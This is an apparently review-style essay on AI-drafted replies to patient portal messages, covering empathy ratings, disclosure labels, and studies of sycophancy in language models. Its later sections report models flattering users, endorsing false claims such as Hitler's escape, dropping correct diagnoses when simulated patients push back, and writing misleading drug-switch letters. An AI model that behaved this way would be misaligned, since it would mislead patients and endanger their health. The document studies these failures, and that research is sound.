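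When raters disliked how a staff reply communicated, they blamed its tone in 45% of cases, compared with 11% for machine drafts. With drafts, they more often complained of wordiness. Some also said a draft was insensitive to how urgent the patient's problem was. This is a more serious fault than a brusque tone if, for example, the patient has a sore calf after a flight, which can be a sign of a blood clot.

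Small and colleagues left out about a third of the messages they reviewed because a rater couldn't judge the reply without the chart. This was sensible for a survey, but those may well be the messages where drafts most often go wrong. The raters also hardly agreed with one another. When several of them scored the same reply for communication, the intraclass correlation was 0.094, which means that only about 9% of the variation in scores came from differences between the replies, and the rest came from the raters and noise. Averaging hundreds of such scores can still reveal a difference between drafts and staff replies, but one doctor's score is a very unreliable measure of a single message.

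In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 30 lay volunteers from a research registry to rate how satisfied they would be with answers to 59 clinical questions from Stanford's patient records. The AI's answers averaged 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.05. This comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the researchers had tried several combinations of model and prompt and showed the volunteers only the one that clinicians had rated best, while the clinicians' answers were the ones they had originally sent.

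Kim and colleagues also found that laypeople's satisfaction didn't match clinicians' empathy ratings. Laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's answers about heart problems, while clinicians rated its answers about hormones and diabetes as the most empathetic. Three specialties provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests that clinicians' ratings are a poor substitute for asking patients.

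Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of machine-drafted replies for patient portals, excluding studies that used public forums, and still found that empathy was one of the drafts' most consistent strengths. The machine's advantage in empathy is therefore not limited to studies that used Reddit, though those studies may have exaggerated it. None of the 23 studies surveyed patients who had received a machine-drafted reply.

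### How much of the difference is length

In every study in Hu and colleagues' review that compared length, the machine's text was considerably longer. This could confound the ratings, because if readers like long replies, a chatbot will score well even when its wording is no warmer than a doctor's.

The most direct test of whether length explains the chatbot's advantage in empathy is very small. In a study that Howcroft and colleagues include, Soroudi and colleagues asked surgeons and other clinicians ten questions about breast reconstruction, and had ChatGPT answer the same questions both at full length and briefly. Medical students rated ChatGPT's replies, long and brief combined, significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians'. The brief replies alone also scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). With only ten questions, the study could have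 missed a smaller advantage, so this result doesn't show that the brief replies had none.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that very short answers lower satisfaction, but that extra length adds little once an answer is long enough. The clinicians' answers averaged 254 characters, or two to three sentences, and the longer ones satisfied people more. The AI's answers averaged 1,471 characters, and their length made no detectable difference to satisfaction. A doctor who wrote five or six sentences instead of two might therefore close a good part of the gap, though none of these studies tested this. Longer answers don't always do better, however. In the 2025 study of questions about medicines, the physicians' replies did better than the chatbot's, although the typical physician's reply had 77 words and the typical chatbot reply had 186.

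Ruben and colleagues examined what the chatbot's longer replies contained. Trained assistants, who didn't know that AI was involved, coded the replies in 65 of the Reddit pairs for 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3. The biggest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with the doctors scoring 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. The chatbot also did more to validate the person's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and to show that it had taken in the details of the question. It offered more reassurance too, but the gap was smaller (1.75 against 1.46).

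The same researchers asked 1,454 members of the public to imagine they had posted the question and to score one reply each. The chatbot's replies scored 3.25 for empathy and the doctors' 2.60, a gap of roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which is less than half the gap the original raters saw in the full set. Among the doctors' replies, the coded features accounted for 62% of the variation in empathy scores, so doctors who wrote with more warmth and structure generally scored higher.

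Arguably, length is part of empathy and researchers shouldn't try to remove it. Patients may value a long reply as a sign that someone took time over it, though a model's draft is no such sign. Clinicians also tend to cut drafts before sending them, as the physician in San Diego did when reducing 103 words to 59, so patients may never see the version that raters found empathetic.

Researchers could test how much length affects ratings of empathy by comparing machine and clinician messages of similar length. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, matched lengths in ten exchanges from patient records by asking ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human had. Participants could tell the replies apart about 65% of the time. The study also asked how much they trusted chatbots, but it didn't ask about empathy.

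### Warm drafts that miss the patient's emotion

In the newest comparison of portal messages, Cao and colleagues had clinicians rate replies by three AI systems to 51 messages from radiation oncology patients. Staff had also replied to the messages, but their replies were not rated. One system was Epic's drafting tool. The other two, built at the Mayo Clinic on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, search the patient's records before writing. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, and the other two systems' drafts averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The gaps were especially large for completeness and empathy.

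Some of the raters' comments help explain the low scores. They complained that Epic's drafts often acknowledged the patient's concern and offered support without answering the question. The supportive phrases weren't enough to earn high empathy scores. Raters may find a reply more caring when it addresses the patient's problem, which would fit Mercer and Reynolds's view that empathy includes understanding and helpful action. Or raters who like a reply may score it higher on everything. The better-rated systems still made mistakes, and one generated an instruction to fast before a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer that doesn't require fasting.

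Lee and colleagues had two primary care doctors review 201 drafts that GPT-3.5 had written in reply to real messages at Ohio State. The doctors checked each draft against a standard framework for good medical communication, noting separately for each of five tasks whether the draft did something well, did something badly, or both. They left a task blank if the message didn't call for it.

| Task | Drafts that did it well | Drafts that did it badly |
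|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 | 35 |
| Setting out next steps | 73 | 39 |
| Asking for information | 43 | 60 |
| Giving information | 43 | 89 |
| Responding to emotion | 9 | 17 |

(The paper's abstract has 7 instead of 17 in the last row. This looks like a misprint, since the percentage beside it, 8.5%, is right for 17.)

The drafts failed to respond properly to emotion almost twice as often as they succeeded. A success was a reply such as "It's natural to feel anxious about this" to a patient who had said she was anxious. In a typical failure, a patient described living with the emotional effects of a condition for a long time, and the draft ignored it. The numbers are small because most of the messages didn't require a response to emotion. The model was also old and had no access to clinic notes.

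This seems to contradict the studies in which raters found machine messages more empathetic than clinicians' messages, but part of the conflict comes from what each study counted as empathy. Lee and colleagues put "I appreciate your update" under rapport. A rater with only one box for "empathy or bedside manner" would probably give credit for it there. Adding the rapport and emotion rows together gives 96 successes and 52 failures, which makes the drafts look fairly good at empathy, although they were good at being polite and much less good at noticing that somebody was upset.

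The two methods also use different standards. A rater comparing two replies can prefer a poor draft if the doctor's reply was worse, while Lee and colleagues compared each draft with what the patient's message called for. They didn't code any replies from clinicians, who might have missed just as many emotions or more. Ruben and colleagues' coders read both chatbot and clinician replies and found more validation in the chatbot's, so careful coding doesn't necessarily reverse the result.

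A doctor may be willing to start from a draft without thinking it good. Lee and colleagues' own two reviewers found at least one failing in 73% of the drafts, yet on average they would have used at least part of 57% of the general drafts and 45% of the clerical ones.

How upset the patient is may also matter. Most of the rating studies used ordinary questions, for which a courteous and thorough reply is usually enough. Baxter and colleagues, whose study Hu and colleagues summarise, compared GPT-3.5's replies to 50 portal messages with a negative tone against the care team's replies. The model's replies were about three times as long, and the researchers warned that its drafts could make an emotional exchange worse. This was the only one of the 23 studies in the review that focused on patients who were already unhappy.

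## Experiments that tell readers a machine wrote the message

Most of these ratings came from people who didn't know who had written each reply. Howcroft and colleagues point out that nearly all the studies they reviewed hid the source, and that the machine's advantage might shrink if readers knew it. Patients may well know, because their clinic chooses to tell them or the law requires it. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers vary the label separately from the text. They show some readers a machine's reply labeled as a doctor's, others a doctor's reply labeled as a machine's, and the rest a correctly labeled reply.

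### Three messages and three labels at Duke

The experiment closest to a real patient portal comes from Duke University Health System in North Carolina. In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a volunteer panel, almost all of whom were past or current patients.

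Over three weeks, the panel members received three invented exchanges, one at a time. One patient asked for a routine refill, one asked about a drug's side effect, and one had a scan that might show cancer. Physicians wrote one reply to each message as they usually would. GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked for accuracy and barely changed. Each reply was labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled, regardless of who had written it.

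On a five-point scale, readers rated the machine's text higher than the physicians' by 0.30 points for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with the human label (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.22) and by 0.09 compared with no label. Most people were satisfied in every condition, including 78% of those who saw the AI label and 82% of those who saw the human label.

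Cavalier and colleagues found no interaction between author and label. The AI label lowered the scores of machine-written and doctor-written replies by about the same amount, so the two effects can be added. Machine text scored 0.30 points higher than a doctor's, and the AI label lowered scores by 0.13 compared with a doctor label. An honestly labelled machine reply would therefore score about 0.17 points higher than a doctor's reply labelled as a doctor's. If the two estimates are independent, the confidence interval for this lead is roughly 0.06 to 0.28. Doctors' messages don't usually carry a label, and the lead over an unlabelled one would be 0.21.

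Patients didn't mind the label detectably more when the message was serious, such as one about cancer, than when it was about a refill. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients hadn't yet formed preferences that vary with the seriousness of the message, or that the sample was too small to reveal them.

The estimated effect of the label is more reliable than the estimated effect of the text. Every reply appeared under all three labels, so differences in wording can't explain the label's effect. But the estimated advantage of machine text comes from only three machine replies and three human ones, and another three doctors might have written kinder messages. The physicians had checked the machine's drafts, so nobody rated a draft with a serious mistake. The people who responded were older and more educated than those who didn't, and they were judging messages about somebody else's health.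 GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and attitudes to AI may have changed since 2023.

### The wording patients preferred

Cavalier and colleagues then asked the same people to rank five ways of disclosing that AI had helped, and 893 replied. The most popular, ranked first by a third of respondents, was also the shortest: "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Duke decided to adopt it.

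This sentence may be popular partly because it discloses so little. It names the doctor as the writer, which is hardly true if she only glanced at a finished draft and pressed send, and "automated tools" could mean a spell-checker. The survey measured which wording people liked, but not whether they understood from it that a machine had written the first version, or whether it would avoid the drop in satisfaction that the AI label caused.

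### Medical advice under different names

Ruben and colleagues also varied both the real author and the stated author, using replies from the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues. They told each reader that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply, and this label was false about half the time. Correctly labeled chatbot replies scored 3.30 out of 5 for empathy, and correctly labeled physician replies scored 2.58. Chatbot replies labeled as a physician's scored highest, at 3.65, and physician replies labeled as a chatbot's scored lowest, at 2.33. Trust followed the same pattern.

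Ruben and colleagues kept only readers who correctly recalled who they were told wrote the message. That left 978 people in the physician-label groups and 476 in the chatbot-label groups. If these groups started out about equal, many people must have missed or forgotten the chatbot label. A label can't lower the ratings of readers who don't notice it, so the average effect on everyone shown the label may be smaller than the effect the experiment measured.

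An AI-drafted portal message that a clinician has reviewed is the work of both, and Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, included a label for this case. In two experiments, they gave 2,280 people the same advice about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux, labelled as coming from a human physician, AI, or a physician working with AI. The third label was accurate, because ChatGPT had written the answers and a physician had edited them.

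Readers found the advice less empathetic and less reliable under either label that mentioned AI. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations compared with the physician label. If one reader saw the physician label and another saw the AI label, the first would give the higher empathy rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The label that mentioned both AI and a physician lowered empathy ratings by nearly as much, 0.26 standard deviations.

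In the second experiment, readers were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved. But they were about as likely to save a link to the service that had supposedly produced it with the AI label (18.5%) as with the physician label (19.3%). People may be curious about a tool even if they don't trust it with their health.

The combined label in the second experiment described a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised, whereas Duke's preferred sentence describes a doctor supported by tools. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted a human and AI together more after being assured that humans would keep making the decisions. A disclosure's effect may therefore depend on whether it mentions the human or the AI first and on what it says each did, but neither team compared these two descriptions.

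### Feeling heard

In the studies from Duke and by Reis and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in another person's place. Psychologists have run similar experiments on people's own troubles, though mostly outside medicine. Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives for *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Each person received a reply from Microsoft's Bing Chat or an untrained human, with a label that correctly or falsely identified the writer as an AI or a human.

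The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label made them feel less heard. The investigators' university quotes Wakslak as saying that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out" (USC, 2024). The label had less effect on people with a favourable view of AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by the machine and the human when both were honestly labelled.

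*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which a model wrote every reply and only the label, human or AI, varied. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them, and felt better after reading them. The result held across reply lengths, delays and models. According to PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, readers of therapy transcripts also gave higher ratings to text they wrongly believed a human had written.

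A recent attempt to repeat these findings had mixed results. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used advice to a friend facing a break-up, written by GPT-4 or by ordinary people. In their first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect on any rating. But the researchers excluded the 31% of recruits who couldn't recall what they had read about the author in the instructions.

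In the second experiment, with 500 participants, Festor and colleagues put the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality and of emotional empathy, meaning how far the writer seemed to share the reader's feelings. It did not significantly affect ratings of whether the writer seemed to understand the friend's feelings or want to help.

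Festor and colleagues' results may differ less from earlier findings than they think. They used a strict threshold for significance (p < 0.01). At the usual threshold of 0.05, the AI label would also have had a significant effect on quality in the first experiment and on all four ratings in the second. They also chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human, which may have made the AI label less believable or less off-putting. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that a label matters more when readers can't overlook it. A line in small type at the bottom of a portal message might barely lower patient satisfaction because few patients would read it.

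The table compares the experiments that used five-point scales. The last column shows how much higher readers rated correctly labelled machine text than correctly labelled human text.

| Experiment and rating | Gain from machine text | Loss from AI label | Lead with honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues, satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Ruben and colleagues, empathy | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
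| Ruben and colleagues, trust | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment, quality | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment, quality | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In all five rows, the machine-written replies' lead over the human ones was larger than the drop caused by the label. But that lead depends heavily on who wrote the human replies. It is smallest in the Duke experiment, the only one in which doctors wrote as they would to their own patients, and largest for empathy when the human replies came from volunteer doctors on Reddit.

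### Choosing whom to hear from

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, sums up this research as "two dueling effects and a paradox". Machine-written replies get higher ratings than human ones, but labeling a reply as AI-written lowers its rating. The paradox is that people tend to choose a human even when they rate the machine's replies more highly.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies in which participants chose whether a human or an AI would write each reply, and actually got a reply from that source. They chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, a fairly mild preference. In two of the studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI more often than not.

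In the fourth study, 148 participants described six situations from their own lives, chose a human or AI source for the reply to each, and came back later to read up to two replies. Although they knew which replies came from AI, they rated these 0.26 points more empathetic than the human ones on a seven-point scale. They also felt more heard after reading the AI replies.

The human replies came from strangers with no responsibility for the person they were writing to. When Wenger and colleagues used a better set of human replies, some by trained crisis responders, the machine's lead in empathy was only 0.18 points, down from 0.83 in the previous study. People also rated only the replies they had chosen. Someone who picks AI for a problem may already expect it to do well, so these ratings are weaker evidence than ratings of replies assigned at random.

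Festor and colleagues report that people in studies by Rubin and colleagues would wait significantly longer for a human reply even when they could have an AI reply at once. Waiting may be reasonable for someone who wants sympathy after a bad week, but it would be risky for the patient with the sore calf if the immediate reply included advice to come in today.

People object more strongly when AI takes over a whole conversation. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* asked participants to judge a process for obtaining a patient's consent to surgery. When the treating surgeon obtained consent, 89% strongly agreed that the process was satisfactory, compared with 82% when a junior doctor did and 45% when an AI system did. People may mind a doctor delegating to a machine much more than to a colleague, but the result probably overstates how much they would mind a machine-drafted message that the doctor has reviewed.

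### Guessing without a label

Disclosure can give patients new information because they usually can't recognise machine text reliably on their own, as the 65% accuracy in the study by Nov and colleagues suggests. Hu and colleagues describe two smaller tests. In one, five volunteers who read answers about enlarged prostates identified the author correctly 59% of the time. In the other, part of a primary care project, five patient advisers couldn't tell human from machine for 76% of the messages.

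The big exception is *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, in which raters recognised nearly every chatbot reply. The replies' length probably helped. A clinician who shortens a draft before sending it removes one of the best clues that a machine wrote it.

When people write most of the messages, readers who are right 65% of the time can still be wrong in most of their suspicions. Suppose a machine drafted 20 of the 100 messages a clinic sends. These readers would correctly suspect 13 of the 20, but they would also suspect 28 of the 80 that a person wrote, so about two-thirds of their suspicions would be wrong.

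Wrong guesses matter because merely suspecting that AI was involved can lower a reader's rating of a message, and in the studies by Rubin and colleagues it did so even for replies labelled as human. A doctor who writes a long, kind message herself may therefore get less credit for it than she would have a few years ago. Perry, one of the investigators, said in the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that if people come to assume every message is AI-generated, "the perceived sincerity, and with it, the emotional connection ..."

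### What a lower rating means

These results support part of Perry's argument that empathy has value because somebody chose to spend effort on it. The same words lose value when readers attribute them to a machine. Rubin and colleagues found that the loss came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings, as Perry's argument would predict. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) studied apologies and messages of blame, and found that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. A patient might similarly think that a kind message shows little about her doctor if a machine helped to write it.

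The evidence on effort fits the argument less well, because participants in the studies by Wenger and colleagues thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies than into the humans', even though they knew which was which. They may have judged effort by how a reply looked, or answered as if the AI were a person. People did feel more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort, and this link was generally stronger for human replies.

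The label may also lower ratings for reasons unrelated to feeling or effort. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, it lowered perceived reliability about as much as perceived empathy, so some readers may have doubted that the advice was right. Others may dislike AI in general, which would fit Yin's finding that the label had less effect on people who viewed AI favourably.

The experiments also give some support to Inzlicht and colleagues, who argue that the recipient's experience is what counts. Many people felt heard by a reply they knew came from a machine, and accurate labels seldom eliminated its advantage. But the argument also depends on people being better off after they feel understood. USC reports that the chatbot's replies in Yin's study were associated with more hope and less distress, though a brief change in mood is much less than an improvement in health.

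A lower rating under an AI label shows that people value the source of a message, but not that the same message harms them when it has no label. If the calf patient would rate a message 4.0 without a label and 3.9 with one, she still receives the same advice, which determines whether she gets an ultrasound. Misleading her about the author may still be wrong, but a satisfaction score can't establish that.

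A lower rating also doesn't show that a label makes patients more careful, since a patient can like a message slightly less and still follow it without question. Cavalier and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that their respondents were free of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because they preferred messages they believed came from clinicians. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), readers found low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers (4.06 and 3.85 out of 5).

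Even explicit warnings may have little effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI system that tended to agree with its users. A label that only identified the system as AI changed none of the measured perceptions, perhaps because participants already knew. Warnings about its tendency to agree slightly reduced participants' trust in it, but participants felt just as understood, and the warnings had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them.

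Reis and colleagues found that a label makes patients less willing to follow advice. If this effect is real, whether it helps patients depends on the advice. Some doubt would protect the calf patient from a draft that told her to stretch and wait a week, but it would put her at risk if the message told her to come in today.

### Finding out later

In these experiments, people learned about the supposed author as part of the study. A patient whose clinic says nothing might learn after a year that a machine wrote the messages, from a news story or a phrase the doctor forgot to delete. The Duke study found no significant difference in satisfaction between messages with no label and messages labelled as human. Anand Chowdhury, one of the investigators, told Healio that patients may assume a human is involved unless someone tells them otherwise. If so, a late discovery would contradict what the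 patient had believed.

The 0.09-point difference between an AI label and no label is therefore a poor estimate of the harm done when a patient discovers that a machine wrote a message. It reflects how people rate one invented message when they have the facts from the start. It doesn't include feeling deceived or doubting older messages the patient had relied on. A patient who took a warm message as proof that her doctor had thought about her leg might wonder what else the doctor hadn't looked at.

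There is very little direct evidence on how patients react when they learn that a machine wrote a message. *Generative AI as Third Agent*, a 2025 review, mentions a patient who was disappointed to discover that she had been talking to a chatbot. It also describes a study of suggested replies outside medicine, in which people who thought their partner was using AI-generated answers found that partner less cooperative. Neither example can show how patients' trust in a doctor changes over months.

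Learning that a machine wrote a message might also affect how patients see the doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician who was or wasn't described as using AI. Describing the physician as using AI only for administration lowered the score for empathy from 4.00 to 3.80 and for trustworthiness from 3.88 to 3.66. It also made people less willing to make an appointment. They were judging a stranger, however, and a patient who has known her doctor for ten years might be more forgiving or feel more let down.

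Research on the messages themselves has mostly not measured trust, and Richter and colleagues found no study in their review that measured trustworthiness directly. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary from November 2026, recommends combining patients' own reports of trust with records of what they do after AI-drafted guidance, such as whether they ask follow-up questions, seek confirmation or seek care. To study late discovery, a clinic could tell one randomly chosen group of patients about the drafts at the start and another group after six months, then compare how often each group wrote about new symptoms. An ethics committee might reasonably refuse to let the clinic wait that long to tell the second group.

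## Tests of warmth and agreement in language models

Telling patients that a machine helped write a message doesn't make the message more accurate. A model that sounds kind may be more likely to confirm what people already believe. Researchers have tested this by making models warmer and counting their mistakes, and by having simulated patients insist on false claims.

### How approval can teach a model to agree

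Developers usually finish training a language model with some form of learning from human preferences. People read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score well. People sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them, so this training can produce flattery even if nobody asks for it.

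Training can also turn raters' slight preference into a model's strong habit. For example, if raters choose a reply that agrees with a patient's mistake over one that corrects it 55% of the time, a model trained on their choices may learn to agree far more often than that.

1. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the gap between the two replies' rewards is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2.
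2. Training raises the reward but penalises the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.2/β).
3. With β at 0.1, a common setting, that is e², or about 7.4.
4. A model that used to agree half the time would now agree about 88% of the time.

Real training mixes many kinds of messages and may stop well before this point, so the 88% figure only shows how a small bias can grow.

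People seem to prefer replies that endorse their actions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on conflicts between people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were more willing to use the same source again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ratings like these have already shaped commercial models, but their experiments don't show this.

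In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher treat human approval as only one possible cause of these effects. Another is that warmth and tact go together in human writing, because people soften hard truths and tell white lies to spare each other. A model that learns to use more warm phrases may also learn the evasions that tend to come with them.

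*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares the pattern of activity inside a model associated with warmth to the pattern associated with obeying harmful requests. If the two are similar, pushing a model towards one would also push it towards the other. They were similar in a small Llama model but not in the Mistral and Qwen models, so this is at best a partial explanation for any link between warmth and obeying harmful requests.

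### Five models before and after warmth training

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested warmth training directly. They started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's 3,667 replies to sound like a message from the user's "closest and most supportive friend". They instructed it to keep every fact, and checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals. They also asked it to reassure users and validate their feelings, so "warmth" in this experiment included some comfort.

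The researchers then fine-tuned five models by training them further on the rewritten replies, which served as examples of the desired style. The new versions were warmer according to both an automatic measure and human raters.

Each model answered the same questions before and after this training: 500 medical exam questions, 500 trivia questions, 500 that invite common misconceptions, and 125 about conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods. The researchers reworded the medical questions so that a relative seemed to be asking, for instance about a 15-year-old brother. GPT-4o graded the free-text answers, and two of the researchers graded a sample as a check.

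The warm versions made more errors than the originals on all four question sets. Their error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on the medical questions and 7.43 points higher on average. The gap reached 11.9 points when the user added a sad remark, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", and was about 11 points when the user stated a wrong answer and seemed to believe it. It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user added an admiring remark.

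The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* compares two answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. An original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version offered to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and mentioned declassified documents that supposedly supported the escape.

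### Other explanations for the errors

Warm replies were shorter than the originals (734 characters against 877), and shorter replies tend to be slightly less accurate, but adjusting for length only reduced the average accuracy gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points. General ability doesn't explain the gap either. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A hospital that checked a friendlier model only on standard benchmarks might therefore miss the drop in accuracy.

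The most informative control was cold training, in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be blunt and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If training on old ChatGPT conversations had by itself caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

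*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this reading. It reports that, in controls using the same data, much of the loss came from "distribution shift" (the conversations differed from the models' earlier training data) rather than from the warm rewriting. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but both could be right if cold rewriting improves answers by removing padding, because that improvement would hide some of the damage from the conversations themselves. The newer paper also found that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy made models more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at being honest about beliefs. Warmth probably does make models less reliable, but the Oxford experiment may overstate the effect.

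### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract in Nature gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, and Oxford's announcement repeats that range without the average of 7.43. The paper doesn't explain why the average is below the range. The detailed results in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), may explain the difference. They list the accuracy each model lost in 18 conditions, which vary by remark and by whether a wrong belief is present. The table shows three of these conditions.

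| Model | Points lost on plain questions | Points lost when the user was sad | Points lost when the user was sad and stated a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Accuracy fell by 10 points or more in about a third of the combinations of model and condition, and most of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32b. The abstract's range therefore seems to describe the bad cases. GPT-4o, initially the most accurate of the five models, lost between about 2 and 8 points. Sadness widened the gap in three models but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

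GPT-4o alone is too little evidence to conclude that better models are safer to make warm, and it also went through a different training procedure, run by OpenAI. Developers have since replaced all five models.

Clinics such as UW Health set the tone with a prompt rather than warmth training. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested this by instructing three of the original models to be warm, and found smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. According to the preprint, the instruction made Llama-70b about 4 points more accurate on plain questions but about 4 points less accurate when a sad user stated a wrong belief. Qwen-32b lost about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a wrong belief. For a clinic that only prompts for a kind tone, the risk looks modest on most messages and greater when the patient is mistaken.

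### Patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis

A patient can also push a model into agreeing when the model hasn't been made warmer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine models diagnose 1,391 cases adapted from medical exam questions and published case reports to read like the patient's own account. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted on a particular condition for three turns. It added no symptoms or test results, so a switch to the patient's diagnosis couldn't be a response to new evidence.

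The patient's wrong belief could be a close distractor (a plausible wrong answer to the same case), an unrelated disease, trouble in an unrelated organ, or a disease with a made-up name. The models adopted the patient's belief 23.2% of the time, excluding the organ problems, which aren't diagnoses. For close distractors, the rate was 32.1%. The two commercial models, both free to the public, did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted close distractors in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, while Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, did so half the time.

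These figures leave out the many cases in which models dropped their first diagnosis for a third one that the patient hadn't mentioned. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close distractors, far more often than it adopted the patient's. Even when the patient expressed only mild doubt, disagreeing without naming a condition, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations on average. Most of these changes weren't useful. On the exam cases, pressure towards a close distractor lowered the models' accuracy by 11 to 32 points, and by about 12 points for each of the two commercial models.

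Models agreed most often, 43% of the time, with patients who said that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years. Some real patients with rare diseases have this history, and a good doctor would reconsider their case by asking about something new or ordering a test. The models changed their answers without doing either.

Manoranjan and colleagues turned off the models' "thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before answering, so the same products might do better or worse in ordinary use. The cases also contained far more clinical detail than most patients would type.

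### When the mistake is in the first message

A draft usually answers a single message, so a more relevant test includes the false claim from the start. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on 500 consumer health questions. The models endorsed the false claim 2.53% of the time when it came with the question, and 6.99% of the time when the user raised it only after the model had answered correctly.

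That is fairly good news for drafts, with some reservations. Ping and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark, SycEval, found the opposite order. The average also hides large differences between questions. Combining both situations, the models endorsed 16.6% of false claims about how common a disease is or who is at risk of it, compared with 1.8 to 5.5% in other categories. Fabricated sources made things worse in a first message, raising the rate from 1.99% with no source to 3.08% with several. (After a correct answer they had the reverse effect, perhaps because the models then spent more of their reasoning on checking the user's evidence.)

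Even a low rate can matter when there are many messages. Clinicians at BJC HealthCare and Washington University receive 5 million messages a year. If one in a hundred contained a false medical claim, and a drafting model endorsed those claims as often as these models did when the user was a layperson (2.01%), it would produce about 1,000 drafts a year that endorse a false claim.

An older experiment, also with single messages, had a much worse result. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a letter telling people that a drug had new side effects and to take another one instead. The two drugs were the same substance under its brand and generic names, like Tylenol and acetaminophen. The models could match such names almost perfectly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama3-8B did so for 47.

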